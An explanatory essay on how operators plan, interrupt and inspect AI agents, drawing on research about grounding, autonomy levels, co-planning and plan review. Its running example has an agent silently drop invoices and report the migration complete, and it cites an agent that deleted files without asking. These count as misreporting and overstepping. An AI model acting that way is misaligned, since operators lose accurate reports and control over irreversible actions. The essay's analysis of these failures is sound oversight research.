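# How people can question, correct and direct AI agents beyond the chat window

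## What has to pass between a person and an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The operator is the person who gives the agent its task, watches over it and answers for the result. An interaction design is the way the two exchange information and control. In chat, the most familiar design, they take turns sending messages. This suits short questions, but when an agent works for an hour on a company's live systems, it and its operator need more from each other. So engineers and researchers have built or proposed other designs for planning such work, interrupting it and examining it afterwards.

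### One task and its vocabulary

Suppose an engineer is responsible for a company's billing service, which stores its records in a database system called MySQL. The company has decided to switch the service to another database system, PostgreSQL. The engineer types a request asking an agent to make the move without changing the service's public interface.

The software that receives this request is the harness, which runs the model and shows its work to the operator. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the engineer's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the engineer or a request for a tool call, which is one action through software, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool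 call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead. Everything from the engineer's request to that message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. The agent may read the code, rewrite the queries, copy the data and run the tests before the engineer types a second message.

Each round lengthens the prompt, and every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can consider at once. When a session nears that limit, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The model then sees earlier instructions only in whatever form the shorter version preserves.

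A trace is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Suppose some old invoices have the date 0000-00-00, which MySQL can store but PostgreSQL rejects. The agent leaves those invoices out. The copy then finishes, the tests pass, and the agent reports in its closing message that the migration is complete.

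The engineer might have wanted to direct, correct or question the agent. Directing an agent means setting its goal and limits, for instance by stating at the start that it must copy every invoice. Correcting it means changing or stopping work under way, as when the engineer sees the first rejected row and tells the agent to keep such invoices with an empty date. Questioning it means finding out what it did and why, which here includes how many invoices the copy omitted and the reason. The engineer can correct the agent in this way only if the harness shows the rejected rows while the copy is still running. Questions can wait until afterwards, but the engineer has to suspect that there is something to ask about.

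### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) traces the effort of using a computer system to two gaps. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the goal is met.

Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. Someone wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the person has to watch it, remember earlier readings and work out the rate. Like the meter, a trace of four hundred tool calls provides the information the engineer needs, but in the wrong form. To learn whether any records are missing, the engineer has to find the command that dropped the invoices among all the other calls. Two columns of row counts, one for each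 database, would show the loss at a glance.

Plain language makes execution easier but can leave more work for evaluation. Hutchins and colleagues ask whether a person can express an intention in an interface language at all, and whether they can do so concisely. English allows both for the billing request. But "move the service" doesn't specify what happens to invalid dates, how long the service may be offline or whether the old database survives. The engineer can easily leave these details out when typing the request, but then has to discover during evaluation how the agent filled the gaps.

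The same paper contrasts two ways of building an interface. In a conversation, person and system exchange descriptions of a world that isn't shown. In a model world, the person acts on visible objects that change in response, as in a spreadsheet, and can use whatever the system displays as part of the next command. Agent interfaces have largely returned to conversation, though some designs mix the two. In co-planning, for example, operator and agent draft and edit a plan together before the agent acts. Hutchins and colleagues also noted that a display or command set closely fitted to one kind of task loses generality. This is a problem for agents, whose appeal is that they take on almost any task. A display of row counts, for instance, helps with database work but not with booking travel.

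### Grounding

In Norman's account of the gulfs, the person does the interpreting. An agent also has to interpret the person's request, and may get it wrong, so the exchange is more like a conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "grounding" for the work people in conversation do to establish that they have understood each other. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan has uttered the question but not succeeded in asking it until Barbara shows that she has understood. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases, in which one person presents something and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding.

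How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. The "grounding criterion" is met when both parties believe that the listener has understood well enough for what they are doing. People need little evidence when they gossip but a lot when they exchange a telephone number. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, an agent about to delete a database should first repeat the database's name.

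Clark and Brennan also hold that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence usually comes as an acknowledgment, a fitting next turn or continued attention. An agent's first tool calls can serve as the next turn. If the agent opens the code of the wrong service, the engineer can tell within seconds that it misunderstood the request, provided that the harness displays the call and the engineer is looking.

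All this is easy face to face and harder in some other media. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties, two of which bear most directly on agents. Cotemporality means that one party receives a message at about the time the other produces it. Simultaneity means that both can send and receive at once. A telephone call has both properties, and email has neither. Without them, a listener can't time an "okay" to the exact step it approves. Taking a turn requires more effort, so people put more into each message. Misunderstandings tend to grow, and a listener who can't interrupt corrects them late.

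A typed chat is somewhere between a phone call and email, but it becomes more like email during a long turn. If the harness holds the engineer's messages until the end of a fifty-minute turn, the engineer can't correct an error from minute five until the turn is over. Some harnesses avoid this with mid-turn steering, which lets the engineer send new instructions while the agent is working.

Slow written media also have advantages. Unlike speech, a trace remains available, so the engineer can go back to the moment when the invoices disappeared. Email also gives the writer time to think, whereas a pause on the telephone can easily be misread. And people can switch media when one fails them. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes a man who may telephone a friend when his email about a restaurant goes unanswered. Similarly, the engineer can bypass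 the agent and query the new database directly.

### A map of what has to get across

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI applied the idea of grounding to agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024). They use "common ground" to mean agreement about goals, the state of the world and likely results, without suggesting that agents understand as people do. They list twelve challenges. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four affect communication in both directions. The right-hand column applies each challenge to the billing service.

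| Direction | What has to get across | In the billing migration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to user | What the agent can do | Whether it can write to the live database, and whether a stop halfway does damage |
| Agent to user | What it is about to do | Leave out invoices with invalid dates |
| Agent to user | What it is doing now | Copying invoices, with some rows failing |
| Agent to user | Side effects | The copying slows down the live service |
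| Agent to user | Whether it reached the goal | Row counts and invoice totals agree in both databases |
| User to agent | The goal | Every invoice ends up in PostgreSQL |
| User to agent | Preferences and limits | No downtime in office hours; keep the old database for a month |
| User to agent | What to change next time | Ask before dropping any record |
| Both | How the user can verify | The engineer can check the agent's report against the data |
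| Both | Consistency | A second trial run treats invalid dates in the same way |
| Both | Level of detail | The engineer sees the failed rows without reading every command |
| Both | Which past exchanges count | A rule from an earlier migration still applies, or has lapsed |

Some of these conflict with each other. Bansal and colleagues describe one agent that gives too little advance notice and another that gives too much. The first manages server storage and deletes old files without asking, including critical project documents. The second runs someone's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change, so its owner overlooks the notice that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. They suggest that agents ask permission for actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps proceed without asking otherwise.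 An agent would then have to judge which actions need permission.

It is also hard to convey what an agent can do. When someone asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, it plotted simulated data. ChatGPT could browse the web at the time, but the command line where it ran code had no internet connection. A user who knew only that it could browse would have expected the real data. Bansal and colleagues conclude that users need to know the conditions under which an ability is available, but doubt that anyone could list them all in useful detail.

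The map is based on its authors' experience of building agents and on earlier literature. They call the list incomplete, most of its cases are hypothetical, and there is no measurement of which challenge does the most harm. For the billing engineer, the gap that matters is that an instruction to change course now has no entry of its own on the user's side of the map, which covers goals, preferences and feedback for next time. Such instructions appear only as a reason the user should be able to see what the agent is doing.

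### Five roles for the person

How much of this has to pass between a person and an agent depends on how much of the work the person keeps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to act without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. The paper's example is a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The billing migration can be divided between the person and the agent in much the same way.

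At the lowest level, the user is an operator. In this role, the engineer plans and carries out the migration, occasionally asking the agent to rewrite a query. As a collaborator, the engineer shares a plan with the agent, takes some of the steps and can take over any of the agent's work at any time. As a consultant, the engineer leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for advice and preferences. The engineer can still pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. As an approver, the engineer hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached a consequential action. As an observer, the engineer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. "Operator" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition given at the start, which covers whoever sets the task and is responsible for the result, at any of the five levels.

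Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. In their example, they hold the model, the tools and the environment fixed and vary only the user's role. Developers can make a highly capable agent consult the user before every action, which gives it low autonomy, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow, simple job. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator still has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Codex partly supports their argument, because its rules for asking permission can change while the model stays the same. By Bolin's account, its harness gives the model written instructions on when to ask the user's permission for a command, and adds a message with the new rules if the approval setting changes during a session.

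The proposed test for assigning a level separates an agent's design from its capability less cleanly. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help, then adds user involvement in steps until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The level is set by the least involvement the agent needs to pass. A better model will need less help, so the agent's level rises with capability even if its design stays the same.

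Lowering an agent's autonomy is also easier than raising it safely. Developers can add a checkpoint to any agent, but they can safely remove checkpoints only if the agent can recognise which of its actions are consequential. Recognising such actions is one of the open problems Feng, McDonald and Zhang list for the approver level. If the billing agent classes the missing invoices as a routine detail, the engineer acting as approver never receives an approval request.

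## Why is most deployed AI limited to chat or one-shot output?

The best-known AI products are chat assistants. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025. Many agents, by contrast, already run without waiting for the next message, and they are now common in programming. But the person responsible for such an agent often has little to do between sending the request and reading the result.

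### Agents on the market and in companies

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The products were chosen from 95 candidates because they were general-purpose and had many users or a major developer. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents, and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for work such as sales or support.

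The Index rates these products on the five levels of autonomy, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. The level can vary within a single product, from level 1 for ordinary chat to as high as level 5 for a "deep research" mode.

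Browser agents work at levels 4 and 5. For two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, Staufer and colleagues found no way for the user to step in during a run. With enterprise agents, an employee sets up the triggers and permitted actions at levels 1 to 2, and the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of the platforms, an event such as a new email can start the agent with no person involved.

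Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously do not: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demos and ran no tests, so a stop control may exist without documentation, though an operator would have trouble finding it in an emergency.

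The Index can't show what share of deployed AI is chat, because it included only products that reach at least level 2. It also left out tools made solely for coding.

Inside companies, agents usually take only a few steps before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025, analysed the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% rely on people to check the output.

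Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Pan and colleagues' sample leans towards their own professional networks, and they advise against treating their figures as fixed rates.

Coding is where deployed AI has most clearly moved beyond chat and one-shot output. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by 21 February 2026. The same team estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Both figures include projects with only a handful of agent-written changes as well as projects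 that an agent mostly wrote. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and had built a large proportion of them almost entirely. It also notes that much agent activity leaves no detectable trace.

### What people do in chat

People bring serious work to chat. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled at random from its chat site, Claude.ai, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of them.

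About a third of the conversations involved no task whose stakes the model could judge. Of the rest, 56% concerned work that affects outsiders, is hard to undo or could do serious damage inside an organisation. This includes the 12% in which a mistake could have severe consequences, as with a contract or a regulatory filing. In 70% of all conversations, the user was trying to learn something.

The model labelled 72% of conversations as led by the person with the AI assisting, and 18% as done by the AI with little or no human input. This AI-led share was 59% for slide decks and 5% for personal medical guidance. However, the labelling instructions defined "human leads" as cases where the AI needs human input to complete the task. An assistant that waits for every prompt will often fit that definition, regardless of who is directing the work.

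In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the entire output at once instead of dividing the task into steps. Yet users most often responded to the output by reworking it substantially. Much of this use amounts to a series of one-shot outputs, each of which the user corrects afterwards. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for the most serious.

About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The most common source, in 42% of those cases, was a vague request that the model misinterpreted.

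The team checked these labels only lightly against human judgement. For each label, they compared their own answers with the model's on ten public conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and the team rewrote the instructions until agreement reached 100% on those same conversations. The study also excludes Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so it describes how people lead a chat but not how they supervise an agent.

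### Why chat became the default

Language models suit alternating messages because they receive no new input while generating a reply. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has criticised turn-based models for this reason.

The mechanism is well documented, but the claim that it explains why chat dominates is conjecture. Coding agents use the same kind of model, yet they work through long turns, and some let users redirect them partway through a turn.

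A text box also needs no new controls when the model takes on a new kind of task. In *Nick Turley*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT recalled that chat was the simplest way to ship at the time, and said he was baffled by how much it took off. Lenny Distilled, a site that collects remarks from the podcast, quotes him saying he was even more baffled by how many people copied it. He also recalled that whenever the team tested more specialised ideas, people wanted to use the product for everything else.

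Turley can speak only for OpenAI. Other companies may have chosen chat for the same reason, or because users had come to expect it. Turley doesn't regard the format as final. He compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system, and said that OpenAI had yet to build its Windows.

Benchmarks may have contributed by rewarding agents that finish tasks alone. *Kolab* (2026) lists tests of autonomous agents on desktop applications, enterprise software, scientific computing and professional documents. One of them, Workflow-GYM, records experts at work but uses the recordings only as demonstrations for evaluating autonomous agents. Such tests can miss how agents collaborate. *RealCLI* (2026) measured both task success and collaboration on the same command-line tasks, and found that models with similar success could differ in how they collaborated.

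The idea that benchmarks shaped products in this way is still conjecture. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used no benchmark set. And a test of unaided work should encourage long autonomous runs rather than chat. Benchmarks more plausibly explain why some autonomous agents offer so few ways to intervene.

Reliability is the best-supported explanation for why companies keep agents' runs short. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately limit the number of steps because problems are complex, an agent's plans vary from run to run and long runs take time. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error spoils the result, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step run about 37%. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can repair some of their own errors, but a person who checks the work every ten steps can catch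 an error before the agent builds on it.

Reliability may also explain why coding is different. A coding agent can compile its program and run tests after each change, which exposes many errors quickly. Pan and colleagues contrast this with insurance agents, whose mistakes may become apparent only through a financial loss or a delayed approval. But tests miss errors they don't cover, and in the billing migration they passed even though invoices were missing.

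The step limits may already be out of date. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since replaced them.

Finally, many people may want a conversation. Someone trying to learn something has a reason to go back and forth, and most users in the Claude.ai sample were doing that. But they had already chosen a chat product, so we can't tell from the sample what they would have done with a different one.

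### The cases against and for chat

In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, which Willison (2023) recommended on his blog, Amelia Wattenberger objects that a text box gives no hint of how to use it. A glove's shape and material show what it is for, but a chat box looks the same as a box for a credit card number, so each user has to discover which prompts work. She would put more of that knowledge into the interface, and her prototype writing assistant has controls for the type of text, its audience and its tone. Henley (2023), in *Natural language is the lazy user interface*, likewise complains that chat puts the whole burden of asking good questions on users.

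Wattenberger also finds it hard to refine a result through chat. She had ChatGPT rewrite a paragraph from *Walden* twice, then had to scroll between the versions line by line to see what had changed. A chat user also has to stop and evaluate after every message, whereas a painter can decide when to step back from the canvas. Agents reverse this problem, since the operator may have too few chances to evaluate the work during an hour-long turn.

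Some things are also easier to show than to describe. In a dialogue by Litt (2025), one character has to explain where they live on a map without pointing, and soon loses their place among the lakes. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in which a model answers a query by building an interface for that task. People preferred these interfaces to chat, with an improvement in preference of up to 72%. That figure is the best case, and it doesn't show whether people caught more errors.

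Ghosh and colleagues are more concerned with judgement. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in formulas and a search engine returns several sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer and hides the intermediate steps. They argue that the cooperative question-and-answer format also makes it less obvious that people can dispute the answer, and that disputing it takes skill and may change little.

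The Claude.ai data give some reason to doubt this. When friction arose, users took steps to resolve it in 79% of conversations. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the labelling model rated the outcome productive 82% of the time. But users can only respond to problems they notice, and these figures can't include wrong answers that nobody questioned.

Anyone who can write a message can start using chat. Typing "remind me to call the dentist tomorrow", an example from Chariot Solutions' *Adding Conversational AI to Your App*, is often quicker than working through menus. Chat also accepts requests that no designer anticipated, such as the billing engineer's request that invoices with invalid dates keep an empty date. Even Conffab's *Post-Chat UI* (2025), which argues that most products need something better, would keep chat as a fallback.

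Chat also leaves a readable record. As *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) explains, the transcript in most chat systems is the model's only memory of the conversation, so the user can check what the model has to work from. But old mistakes and abandoned ideas stay in the transcript and continue to influence the replies.

One remedy is to let conversations branch. *Conversations in Space* (2026) describes CanvasConvo, which keeps the ordinary chat but adds a map of the conversation where users can start new branches. This helped users explore alternatives, but they had trouble merging divergent branches and telling which earlier messages still affected a branch.

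### Controls around the chat window

Many agent products keep the text box and add controls around it. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 publicly available or documented systems that carry out several steps and use tools, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and the code editor Cursor. Three of the researchers read papers, watched demos and tried the systems where they could. They collected screenshots of individual controls and grouped them by function into six design patterns. The last column of the table lists difficulties they raise.

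| Design pattern | What it offers the user | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step view of the work, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not reflect the model's actual process, and too much detail overwhelms the reader |
| Control transfer | A way to pause the agent, or to take over its browser or one of its steps | The system has to deal safely with actions already in progress |
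| Watch mode | Direct supervision while the agent handles sensitive pages, such as a bank's, and records less of what is on them | The user may stop paying attention, and frequent use interrupts the work |
| Custom rules | A say in how the agent takes consequential actions and when it must ask | Rules can be ambiguous, or can disable built-in safeguards |
| Editable memory | A way to read, correct and delete what the agent has stored | Developers can bury the option in a settings menu |
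| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and whether the isolation is holding | There is no agreed measure of that, and a poor one gives false reassurance |

The analysis identifies controls but doesn't report how many of the 22 systems have each one or test whether they help. Nine of the systems come with academic papers, so some of the controls may be hard to find in commercial products. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' Index, ten show a detailed trace with the model's reasoning, and five offer some form of watch mode.

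Feng and colleagues want regulators to require such controls, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Otherwise, they argue, developers might remove the controls for convenience or under market pressure. Feng and colleagues would start with the controls that developers have the least reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's thoughts because users find this helpful, but few report whether the agent's sandbox is still secure. They also recommend testing how any new rule affects users, in case it backfires.

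## How can an operator direct an agent before it acts?

A prompt usually leaves out whatever seems too obvious to type. The billing engineer, for example, didn't add that no invoice may go missing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists security, performance and maintainability among the requirements that experienced developers consider even when nobody states them. One developer it quotes describes a request to stop at a point T. A literal solution stops there, but a good one adds a setting for how long to stop.

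Operators discover other requirements only when they see some of the work. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) observed that several researchers exploring the literature with an agent worked out what they wanted to look into only after the first steps had produced results. A longer prompt can include only what the operator already knows. Several designs therefore give the operator a draft to react to before the agent starts work.

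### Co-planning in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft prototype that supports co-planning for tasks involving websites, code and files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, talks to the user and assigns steps to specialised agents, such as one that browses the web and one that writes code.

When a user submits a task, the Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear, and asks the user a question if it isn't. It then drafts a plan that gives each step a title, some detail and the name of the agent assigned to it. For example, if the user asks for a list of recent papers on a topic, the browsing agent finds the papers in step one and the coding agent writes the list to a file in step two.

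The plan appears in an editor, where the user can reword, add or delete steps, or type a message asking for changes. The Orchestrator then produces an updated version for review. This repeats until the user accepts the plan, and execution starts only after that.

During execution, the Orchestrator tracks the current step. Before each new instruction to an agent, it checks whether the step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, it drafts another, which the user must also approve. The user can pause the run, use the agent's browser window to make a change, such as choosing a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then let the agent continue. The Orchestrator can also ask the user to solve a CAPTCHA or suggest a substitute for an out-of-stock product.

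Mozannar and colleagues give four reasons for having the user and agent plan together. It exposes misunderstandings before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task. It also lets users add what they know about how to do the task, even when the request is clear. For example, someone buying a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. In some fields, the user may be a better planner than the agent. Finally, a user who has agreed to the steps can monitor the agent less closely while it works.

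The handovers exist because agents meet unforeseen obstacles that a person can sometimes get past. To keep interruptions rare, the Orchestrator is instructed to ask for help only after the other agents have failed. Plans are written as plain sentences because users find these easier to understand than a program, although the format can't express branches or parallel steps.

The first evaluation of these features used simulated users, which were language models playing the part of a person. It included 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, and 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model than the agents. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user that ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written solution plan for each task.

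Co-planning doesn't account for all of these gains. Besides commenting on the plan, the simulated user helped when the agents got stuck and answered the question itself if the agents never did. The better-informed simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But real people rarely have a correct solution available. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study in which people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through tasks with an agent, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones.

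The evaluation with real users was smaller and mostly qualitative. Twelve people spent an hour with Magentic-UI, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven talked about editing plans before the agents carried them out, usually to add their own preferences. Four found that the agents followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed when their changes had no effect. Five thought the plans were wordy or crammed several ideas into one step.

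The participants gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five of the twelve wanted to use it frequently. Mozannar and colleagues didn't compare it with a version without co-planning or measure productivity. So people will edit a plan if they can, but we can't tell from this study how much better the results are when they do.

### One wrong assumption in the billing plan

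Suppose the agent drafts this plan for the migration:

1. Create tables in PostgreSQL that match the MySQL tables.
2. Copy the records, skipping rows with corrupt dates.
3. Rewrite the service's queries, run the tests and switch the live service to PostgreSQL.
4. Delete the MySQL database.

The wrong assumption is in step 2. The rows with the date 0000-00-00 are real invoices that the company needs. An engineer who notices this in the plan can fix it in a few minutes by changing step 1 to allow the date column to be empty and step 2 to copy those invoices with an empty date.

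After step 3, the live service is running without the invoices and customers' balances may be wrong. The engineer has to compare the two databases to find the missing rows, alter a table that is in use, check every piece of code that expects a date, insert the invoices and correct any statements sent in the meantime. Switching back to MySQL is also awkward, because it lacks every invoice created since the move. After step 4, the missing invoices survive only if someone kept a backup.

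The engineer can make the early correction only because step 2 mentions the corrupt dates. If the step were just "copy the records", the engineer would have nothing to object to. The agent itself might not learn about the dates until PostgreSQL rejected them.

### Plan modes in coding agents

Many coding agents can investigate before they plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates a plan mode for spreadsheets, explains that in such a mode the agent typically asks clarifying questions and presents a plan for review, then starts the task once the user agrees. Until then, Snowflake's agent can read files, search documentation and ask questions, but it can't modify files or run destructive commands, according to the company's *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

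If the billing agent can also run read-only queries, it could count the invoices with invalid dates and ask the engineer what to do with them. The engineer can then give an instruction they couldn't have included in the original prompt, because they didn't know about those invoices.

The resulting plan can contain more than steps. JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, a guide to its agent Junie, describes the plan as a design document that covers the scope, the key decisions and the reasoning behind them. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes a file with seven sections: the goal, context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. The engineer can remove a file from the list or tighten a verification criterion, even if they hadn't thought of either before reading the plan.

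The restrictions can also leave an agent stuck. An earlier version of that terminal agent switched itself into and out of a planning state. Sometimes it failed to switch out, and it stayed read-only until a person intervened. Its developers now delegate planning to a second agent, so the main one never changes state.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that well-structured plans let developers leave agents unattended, in one case for days. Some developers had several agents work on a plan and looked for weak assumptions where the agents disagreed. These findings are based on developers' own accounts, without a comparison group.

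Usage figures suggest that people take plans seriously. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They also make about 70% of the planning decisions, according to a second-hand account, Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding*.

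### Specifications and standing instructions

An instruction typed into a session may disappear when the session ends, or lose detail when the harness compacts the conversation, so operators can put instructions they want to keep in a file. A specification describes one piece of work, including what the result must do and how to check it. A standing instruction file contains rules for every task in a project, and coding agents load it at the start of a session. Claude Code uses a file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex uses AGENTS.md.

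A specification for the migration could require both databases to have the same number of invoices with the same total value. An agent that skipped the invoices with invalid dates would then fail to meet the specification, even if the engineer had never heard of those dates. This is an advantage over a list of steps, which helps only with problems that someone has foreseen. Developers can also specify by example. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers often gave the agent a partial implementation to build on.

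Standing instructions suit rules that the operator would otherwise have to repeat, such as following the company's coding practices. A billing team might add that agents must never delete a customer record without asking. Standing instructions can also prescribe a procedure. *From Plan to Action* (2026) describes one that the makers of the coding agent SWE-agent wrote into its built-in prompt: find the relevant code, reproduce the problem, write a fix and validate it.

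There is little evidence on whether written plans and specifications improve the work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that open-source projects keep alongside their code. The files most often contained implementation steps, the files and locations involved, and tests. None clarified requirements or explored designs, the kind of planning that would have helped with the invoices. The study calls the effect on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing how quickly projects accept changes made with and without a plan file, and how often they later reverse them.

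### Dividing the steps in Cocoa

Feng, Pu and colleagues built Cocoa, a document editor that lets researchers reserve steps for themselves in advance. The researcher highlights a question in their project notes, the agent proposes several plans, and the researcher picks one and edits it. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. For instance, the agent might list relevant topics, wait while the researcher chooses a few important papers, and then search for related ones.

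A prompt could describe that division of labour, but the user would have to work out every handover before seeing a plan. Cocoa also lets the user edit a step's result before the next step uses it, for example by removing irrelevant papers. The user can run the steps one at a time or all at once. If an edit changes the direction of the work, the agent rewrites the later steps to match.

Feng, Pu and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat interface to the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both on open questions from their own projects. They rated how easily they could steer each system towards something helpful, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and chat a median of 3. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly.

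Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output with Cocoa and 54% with chat. With Cocoa, they spent more of the session changing the output, and they edited 28 of the 86 steps. The chat version had no editable plan, so some of the benefit may come from being able to edit any plan, regardless of who does each step.

In the lab, most participants assigned every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa on real projects for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, including deep reading, experiments and the core research idea. They also revised their plans as results came in.

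The billing engineer could use the same arrangement. The agent would run a trial copy, the engineer would decide what to do with the rejected rows, and then the agent would run the real copy. The engineer wouldn't need to know about the invalid dates when writing the plan.

### Plans that look right

An operator who reviews a plan still has to notice what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. In a simulated environment, the agent handled six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. Its plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could correct the agent's actions during execution, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

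Most people trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% expected each flawed plan to give the correct result. On these tasks, being able to edit made no significant difference to how well people's trust matched the quality of the plan. One participant admitted mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

One task involved two currency exchanges, which the agent's plan combined in a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of the exchanges. The tutorial had explained this rule, and the editor had a button for splitting steps. Even so, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the correct result.

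Editing also made good plans worse. The original plan for the alarm task scored 5 out of 5 for quality, but the average after editing was 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The task succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases when people left the plan alone and in 75% to 82% when they could edit it.

Some errors appeared only during execution. In the task about a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct the agent's actions, the success rate on this task rose from 6% or less to over 20%. Across all six tasks, however, no group did significantly better than the others, and the people who were more involved reported a heavier mental load and less confidence.

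GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current agents would probably avoid many of these errors. The participants were also working on tasks the researchers had set, so they had few preferences of their own to add, whereas Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to add preferences. Better models may not fix the misplaced trust as easily, since they can also write more convincing plans.

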